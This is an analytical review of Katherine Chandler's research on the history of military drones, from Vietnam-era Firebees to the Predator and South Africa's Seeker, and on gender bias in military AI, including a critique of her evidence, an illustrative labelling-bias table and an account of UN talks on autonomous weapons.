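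Between 1970 and 1972 a low-flying version flew more than 1,000 missions in an operation named Buffalo Hunter. Major Paul Elder reviewed it for the Air Force in July 1973. The drones had photographed almost 5,000 of some 13,000 high-priority targets, a success rate of just under 40 percent. Some of the trouble was organisational, because Strategic Air Command chose the targets and planned the routes from Omaha. A general in the region complained that its procedures were "cumbersome, time-consuming" and too slow to keep up with changes in the weather and the enemy's defences. Elder nevertheless saw the drone as a forerunner of future weapons, noting that the operation had "never lost a crew member".

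Chandler uses these misses to dispute the idea that a camera in the sky sees everything, and her figures are enough to refute it. But they cannot show that Buffalo Hunter's drones did the job badly. Five thousand targets in about a thousand flights is roughly five per flight, under cloud and against defences that made it dangerous to send a pilot, and Chandler gives no comparable figure for piloted planes, which took most of the reconnaissance photographs of Vietnam.

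Chandler's best example is a pair of film strips from October 1968. One shows thatched roofs, ponds and fields, with anti-aircraft guns in a corner. In the published version, successive enlargements cut away the village until only the numbered guns remain, which shows how an analyst turns a place where people live into a target. The other strip shows villagers on a road looking straight up at a drone. Their faces are visible only because the drone's altitude control failed and it flew under a power line, at about 150 feet instead of 1,500. Chandler reads a good deal into a single accident, but she is right that the villagers knew about an aircraft that the American public did not know about.

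Americans learned of the reconnaissance drone in August 1969, when operators lost control of one on a test flight over New Mexico and released its parachute. The drone drifted over a plutonium plant, dripping fuel, and landed behind the fence of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, in full view of residents. The Air Force then had to admit that the drone existed. This is one of the few crashes in Chandler's history that revealed something the government was hiding, though few details came out.

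### Lebanon, the Pioneer and the bribes

American interest faded after Vietnam. By 1982, according to the editor of a history of the Ryan drones, the United States operated no remotely piloted vehicles except targets. Israel had bought reconnaissance Firebees in 1971. Ryan had filed them under a model number for target drones, and the State Department approved the sale on that basis. Yet Ballweg, by then the company's representative in Washington, openly explained what they were for. Former Ryan employees William Wagner and William Sloan wrote that the department regarded the sale as defensive because such drones, "being unmanned, are considered nonpolitical", and because they carried no weapons.

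This remark comes closest, of all those Chandler collected, to stating her thesis in her subjects' words. But it is the company's account of the department's thinking, and the drones' lack of weapons was an ordinary reason to call them defensive.

On 9 June 1982, at the start of its war in Lebanon, Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley. Drones gave off false signals that made Syrian radar operators think planes were coming, so the Syrians fired most of their missiles at the drones. Israeli fighters struck while the batteries were reloading. Other drones circled overhead and sent live video of the batteries' positions to commanders, who no longer had to wait for film. In two hours Israel destroyed most of the missile defences and at least 22 Syrian aircraft.

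American officers took notice. *Empty Cockpit* (1984), published in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, bases its case for remotely piloted vehicles on smaller sensors, stronger enemy defences and the rising price of other weapons. The Navy acquired a version of the Israeli video drone, named it the Pioneer, tested it in 1985 and used it in the 1991 war against Iraq.

A review in Society and Space reports that the Navy's purchase of the aircraft involved bribes and preferential contracts, and that Chandler describes the affair as the largest case of military corruption the FBI had handled. The review dates the purchase to 1991, but the Navy had been testing the aircraft six years earlier, so 1991 is probably the year of the prosecution. Chandler draws on the anthropologist Akhil Gupta, who studied how people talk about corruption in India, to challenge the habit of treating corruption as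 a problem of poor countries.

She also uses "corruption" in the sense of a damaged computer file. Drone images are corrupted because they contain errors, and so is the history of drones, in which a tidy story of progress has overwritten the politics. "The claim to being all-seeing", she writes, is "error-prone and ultimately undecipherable". Hall finds the double meaning useful and builds on it when she proposes applying "unmanning" to police cameras.

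Chandler's wordplay compares the bribery in the Pioneer affair to a faulty file, which obscures who was responsible. A garbled image may be nobody's fault, but a bribe has a giver and a taker, and a court can establish what each of them knew. The Pioneer affair is a rare case in this history in which investigators could identify particular people who had done something wrong. The comparison also misdescribes the images taken over Lebanon, which Israeli commanders could read well enough to find the missile batteries.

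### From the Pioneer to the Predator

In the book, Chandler connects the Israeli drones with a prototype of the Predator. Her dissertation adds that Big Safari, an Air Force programme for converting aircraft quickly and with few approvals, funded the first reconnaissance Firebees. In 2000 the same programme put missiles on the Predator, which reached Afghanistan sixteen months later. Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, where Ryan's engineers had tested the converted Firebee in 1962, became the main training centre for Predator and Reaper crews.

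The aircraft themselves had much less in common. The Firebee followed a preset route and brought back film, while the Predator's crew steered it by satellite and watched live video. Chandler herself notes how much digital computing, new materials and satellites had changed the drone.

Even identical hardware would not prove that the politics stayed the same. The Firebee's makers changed remarkably little to turn it from a gunnery target into a spy plane. Meanwhile, the argument about sparing aircrew passed almost intact from the television-guided assault drones of the Second World War to Elder's report of 1973, although the machines had changed completely. The idea may even have come before the machines. The podcast version of the Hoover Institution's *The Hand Behind Unmanned* opens with a legend that General Arnold, having just won the Second World War with piloted planes, predicted that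 the next war might be fought by planes "with no men in them at all". If officers wanted such aircraft for decades before they had them, the continuity may lie in their beliefs.

To show that a policy continued, a historian needs to show that people knowingly adopted it. Chandler's possible evidence is a 1986 CIA report on the Lebanon war. Society and Space summarises her as arguing that the American military later adopted the drone tactics described in the report and presented them as legitimate targeted killing, though they might once have counted as terrorism. If officials drew on the report when they designed the later strikes, that would show the policy continued. The Bekaa Valley alone doesn't show this, because the drones there found and deceived missile batteries in a battle between two armies, while the Predator crew of February 2002 fired on a few men whom nobody had identified.

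Chandler's own method is also a reason not to draw too firm a line from Big Safari and Lebanon to targeted killing. In the book, she writes of separate histories of targeting "that we connect, partially, in hindsight". That description fits the evidence from these cases better than it fits a claim that targeted killing grew out of them.

### The Seeker and "Drone Publics"

Israel also supplied drones to South Africa under apartheid. Chandler wrote about this history in "Apartheid Drone", a 2022 article in *Social Studies of Science* about the Seeker, a South African surveillance drone. The article's subtitle refers to the drone's "hidden genealogies" and to "infrastructures of militarism".

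South Africa's air force bought its first five Israeli Scout drones in 1980, as the war in Angola grew, according to African Defence's *A History of South African UAVs*. Military Periscope records that South Africa then developed the Seeker from the Scout with Israeli help. The state arms company Armscor had founded the Seeker's manufacturer, Kentron, in 1978, a year after the United Nations tightened its arms embargo. Israel was one of the few countries still providing South Africa with military technology, according to NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview*. Both governments therefore had good reason to be discreet about where the drone came from, which gives the phrase "hidden genealogies" an obvious meaning.

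South Africa used the Seeker where air defences put piloted reconnaissance jets and their crews at risk, according to saairforce.co.za's *Seeker 1*. The apartheid government could justify the drone with the same argument Ryan's engineers had made to the Pentagon. That supports Chandler's view that the promise of saving pilots tends to keep people from asking what the flights are for. It also shows that the promise reveals little about the politics of whoever makes it.

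Her next project, "Drone Publics", has a pilot grant from her university. Georgetown University's *Kate Chandler* describes her recent work as a study of how politics is bound up with everyday technologies, including email, PowerPoint and drones for commercial, humanitarian and medical use, but reports no findings. Other researchers are further along in studying delivery drones in Africa. Lockhart and co-authors, for instance, examine how certain African countries became testing grounds while strict airspace rules held back such services in much of the world.

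There is now a literature on military drones in Africa, much of it by African scholars. Small Wars Journal's *African Drones* (2026) summarises a review of *Drones in the African Battlespaces*, a collection edited by Wayne Stephen Coetzee and Dries Putter. The reviewer, Lisa Campbell, stresses that Africa is an active arena in the competition over drones and their production, not just a place where outsiders use them. The Seeker, which South Africa built for its own war, was an early example of African production.

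## Gender bias in military AI and the attempt to regulate it

In her history of drones, Chandler looks for the people involved in drone warfare whom the word "unmanned" leaves out. In her work on AI, she asks which people its makers had in mind. Engineers try to copy human abilities in machines, but Chandler (2021) argues in *Does Military AI Have Gender?* that AI systems also shape ideas of what a human is, because they "normalize a particular 'human' through their models".

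Most current AI is machine learning. Engineers collect examples, pay people to label them, and let a program find statistical patterns that connect examples with labels, instead of writing the rules by hand. Then they test the program on more examples and hand it to users. Chandler thinks gender norms can enter at each of these stages. At the labelling stage, for example, piecework labourers sorted ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million pictures, into over 20,000 categories. Tools trained on it labelled a white woman in a wedding dress as a bride, but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art.

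Armed forces build on the same data and models, so Chandler expects them to inherit the same faults. She imagines a translation program that turns a person of unknown sex into a man in an intelligence report, a recruiting program that passes over qualified women because few women served in the past, and a cockpit that doesn't respond to a woman pilot's voice. None of these cases is documented, and she admits that there is less research on military systems. But she points to a 2020 statement by Nand Mulchandani, chief technology officer of the Pentagon's AI centre, that the data behind current systems did not represent the world's terrain "or even things like faces". She concludes that every military AI system, including those for personnel and logistics, should go through a gender-based review. Its makers would have to show how it represents and responds to gender, and what they have done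 about any harmful effects.

### Checking the civilian evidence

Because there is so little military evidence, the argument depends on civilian findings, some of which are weaker than they look. Chandler cites a review in which 44 percent of 133 AI systems showed gender bias. As she notes, the review covered only biased systems, so the figure cannot show how common gender bias is in AI generally. A later UNIDIR fact sheet by Shimona Mohan and Dongyoun Cho omits this qualification and calls them "133 AI systems employed across sectors", which makes it sound as if nearly half of all AI systems had gender bias.

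Chandler's figure for speech recognition is wrong. She writes that one program was 70 percent more likely to recognise men's speech accurately than women's, and cites Tatman (2017), *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*. Tatman compared captions for 80 people reading lists of single words, chosen because speakers pronounce them differently. The captions had more errors for women, but the paper contains no 70 percent figure. That figure comes from Tatman's comments on an earlier check of 50 videos, reported in Larson's Daily Dot article *Research shows gender bias in Google's voice recognition*. It means that if you picked a man and a woman at random from that sample, the man's captions had an almost 70 percent chance of being more accurate, compared with 50 percent if gender made no difference. According to the Eticas Foundation, the captions got 60 percent of the average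 man's words right and 47 percent of the average woman's, so a man's word was about 28 percent more likely to be captioned correctly.

That is still a large gap, but when Tatman and Kasten (2017) retested YouTube's captions, along with Microsoft's system, in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, they found no reliable difference in accuracy between men and women in either. The accuracy of YouTube's captions did differ by dialect and race.

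Recent work suggests the same. *AHELM* (2025), an evaluation of models that process audio, found no significant difference by the speaker's sex in most cases. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, a paper with a co-author at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested nine speech models on two sets of recordings. On one set, gender made almost no difference. On the other, called Fair-Speech, men fared worse, and one model's error rate for one sex was 2.4 times its rate for the other. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that men do far worse on Fair-Speech than in comparable studies, so the recordings may be partly responsible. Race mattered more consistently. All nine models made the most errors with Black speakers, and the most accurate model made about 8.5 errors per hundred words for them,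 against 2.8 for white speakers. An air force concerned about bias in its voice controls today would do better to start with race and accent than with sex.

Chandler's evidence about faces is stronger. It comes from the *Gender Shades* study, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that classified faces as male or female. Chandler calls this facial recognition, but the task is narrower. Error rates were below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men and up to 35 percent for darker-skinned women. The companies that made the programs later reduced the gaps substantially, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026).

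In a 2021 commentary for The Global Observatory, Chandler suggests that an AI system might not recognise a woman of colour near a fortification as human at all. *Gender Shades* doesn't support that fear, because a program that misclassifies a woman as a man has still detected a person. It lends some support to another of her examples, in which a system mistakes a group of women and children with partly covered faces for men of military age, an error that could get them killed in a war.

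### Telling civilians from combatants

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Chandler describes an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks, armed with spears, to attack balloons. Red balloons represented enemy fighters and the other colours represented civilians. Some cadets programmed their tanks to turn away from civilians, while others let them pop every balloon. Chandler objects that colour-coding the balloons removed the hard part of the task, which is telling fighters from civilians.

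In Afghanistan, Chandler writes, whether a person was an acceptable target often depended on gender and age. A program trained on data from that war would probably learn to treat men of military age as targets, and so "fix a contingent determination as a rule". Removing sex and age from the data might not help, since the program could learn the same pattern from clothing or weapons.

A program like this could also pass its tests. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, for example, there are 40 fighters, all of them men, but whoever labels the data marks every adult man as a combatant.

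| Group (invented numbers) | People | Label | Flagged by the model | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 40 | Combatant | 39 | 1 |
| Civilian men | 360 | Combatant | 351 | 9 |
| Women and children | 600 | Civilian | 5 | 595 |

The model's predictions match the labels for 985 of the 1,000 people, or 98.5 percent, but they are actually correct for 643 people. Of the 395 people it flags, 356 are civilians.

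Chandler's review has four main safeguards: documented data, tests by group, test scenarios separate from the training data, and independent reviewers who include experts on gender. Testing by group would miss a bias against men here. Measured against the labels, the model is 97.5 percent accurate for men and 99.2 percent for women and children, which looks fair. The tester can't calculate how often the model flags civilian men, because the labels don't mark any men as civilians.

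*Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) shows that a single accuracy figure for facial recognition can hide large differences in error rates between groups. Calculating accuracy separately for each group helps only if someone knows the correct classifications. Chandler's example of a group test is a smile-detection program that often wrongly classified older men as smiling. People can check that program's results by looking at the photographs, but they can't tell from a photograph whether a man is a civilian.

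Separate test scenarios have the same problem. When researchers tested image-recognition programs on new photographs of objects tipped over or shot at odd angles, accuracy fell from 97 percent to between 50 and 55 percent. They could measure the drop because they knew what the objects were. If the same people label pictures from another province by the same rule, the model will get the same inflated score. New scenarios would still catch other faults, such as a model's reliance on Afghan dress. They also matter for speech models, because cockpits are noisy. The model that performed most evenly across accents in clean recordings became much less even when Ginjala and colleagues added noise.

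Documentation would expose the error if it stated how the labellers decided who was a combatant; the source and date of the images would not be enough. Outside reviewers are the most likely to ask for the labelling rule, but to measure the damage they would also need someone to find out who the people in the pictures were. This would take work like that of the reporters who questioned villagers after the Predator strike of February 2002.

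Few militaries seem ready to address gender bias in AI. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) summarises a March 2026 discussion in Geneva among 36 experts, including military lawyers, diplomats and technologists. The experts also worried that AI would over-identify men as combatants, and gave the example of young men who carry guns for hunting or ceremonies. They said too few systems exist for assessing civilian harm and applying the lessons to AI development.

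Even with correct labels, an imperfect model will tend to suspect more civilian men than civilian women if nearly all fighters are men. The makers of a program that predicted reoffending were criticized for a similar disparity, and replied that their statistics were accurate and the differences reflected an unequal society. Chandler's definition of gender bias covers such cases, because a statistically accurate model can still privilege one gender. But she does not say how large a gap between civilian men and women a targeting system could have and still pass her review.

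### Accuracy for people who may be killed

Chandler acknowledges a contradiction in her proposal. The people whom a targeting system must represent accurately, she writes, "are also targets who can be killed". Representing them better requires collecting more data about them, and she expects that for many people inclusion will mean more surveillance. She also warns that armed forces could use relief data as a weapon. Participants at the DCAF discussion praised Ukraine's DELTA system for recording civilians' movements and counting adults and children separately, so that aid workers could send what children needed. An enemy who wanted to attack civilians could use the same records.

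Disclosing which signs a model uses to identify civilians also carries a risk, because soldiers could imitate them. Chandler points out that the disguise might involve gender. Real civilians would then look more suspicious. Her review would therefore have to keep some findings from the public, which would make the review harder for outsiders to check.

Critics of autonomous weapons can make the more basic objection that a gender review could make a weapon respectable when, even if fairer, it is still a weapon. Some participants at the DCAF discussion raised this danger, while others answered that the review's framework still draws attention to harm and strengthens accountability.

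Chandler supports prohibitions alongside the review. She endorses calls to limit autonomous weapons, including the Red Cross's recommendation to rule out autonomous target recognition against people, and says that military AI with the potential to continue or worsen gender-based harm should face a moratorium or a ban. Her strongest reply is that banning autonomous weapons would not be enough, because armed forces use AI for much else. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not cover software that suggests targets to an officer, which is already in use. But her own threshold for a ban is too vague. Almost any weapon has the potential to continue gender-based harm, so a strict reading would prohibit nearly everything and leave little to review.

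A review also can't help when outsiders know nothing about the system. In March 2020, during fighting in Libya, drones able to select human targets may have attacked retreating forces. Chandler notes that it is unclear whether anyone was steering them, and that nobody has disclosed what model the drones used. The manufacturer's promotional video shows a munition exploding in front of a square target. She argues that users of such weapons can exploit this uncertainty to deflect criticism, much as she argued that the word "unmanned" lets officials disavow their choices.

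### Bias in the Geneva talks

States discuss these weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the UNIDIR fact sheet, delegates in 2017 and 2018 mentioned gender perspectives and the balance of men and women in delegations. From 2019 they also discussed bias in data and algorithms.

In September 2021, states were due to negotiate a draft that named "social biases, including gender and racial bias". Some objected, partly because they wanted more research on whether AI systems were biased at all. In her Global Observatory commentary, Chandler called this surprising and answered with her civilian examples. Those examples justified naming the risk but were not enough to estimate its size. The request for more research was also convenient, since the states that build military AI are best placed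 to do it.

Gender bias stayed on the agenda in 2022 and 2023 but was missing from the group's final documents. In 2024 several states submitted a working paper on ways to address bias. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), based on transcripts of that year's sessions, found deadlocks over how to implement commitments on all three subjects.

By the end of 2025, the group's draft mentioned bias again. Under *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states would take measures to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". The clause doesn't mention gender, but the word "unintended" is a bigger weakness. If a military chooses to count every adult man as a combatant, the bias in its labels is intentional, and the clause would not cover it.

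The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that in March 2026 the number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week. Russia and the United States were among those that opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough, according to Reuters (2026). The chair issued another version in June and was still suggesting changes to the group's final report at the end of August, according to documents listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. In November the convention's members met in Geneva but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), so there is not yet a treaty that could include a clause on bias.

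Individual states could still act without a treaty. International law already requires many of them to review new weapons before using them, and UNIDIR's fact sheet recommends adding a gender review to that process. Participants at the DCAF discussion also wanted governments to write legal requirements into contracts with AI companies. National action of this kind depends on defence ministries wanting it. Chandler tied her review to the UN's Women, Peace and Security agenda, which began with a Security Council resolution in 2000, and one participant said the agenda "is not a popular subject in the military at the moment".

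### Distributed agency

Chandler is now expanding the 2021 report as a fellow at UNIDIR. She is studying how technical systems and the social assumptions in them interact with international law and norms on the use of force, and which ideas of human difference those rules already contain. The Independent Research Fund Denmark funds her Danish project, The Distributed Agency of Humans and Machines in Military Applications of AI. "Distributed agency" means people and machines acting together, which she had already found in drones.

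As with drone strikes, the idea does not settle which people are responsible. The DCAF participants agreed that legal responsibility stays with people and states. They also warned that an operator who is tired or short of time may "rubber-stamp" whatever the software recommends. Many proposals for regulation rely on a person to approve each attack, but that person may have had less influence over the choice of target than whoever decided, years earlier, to label every man in the training data a combatant.
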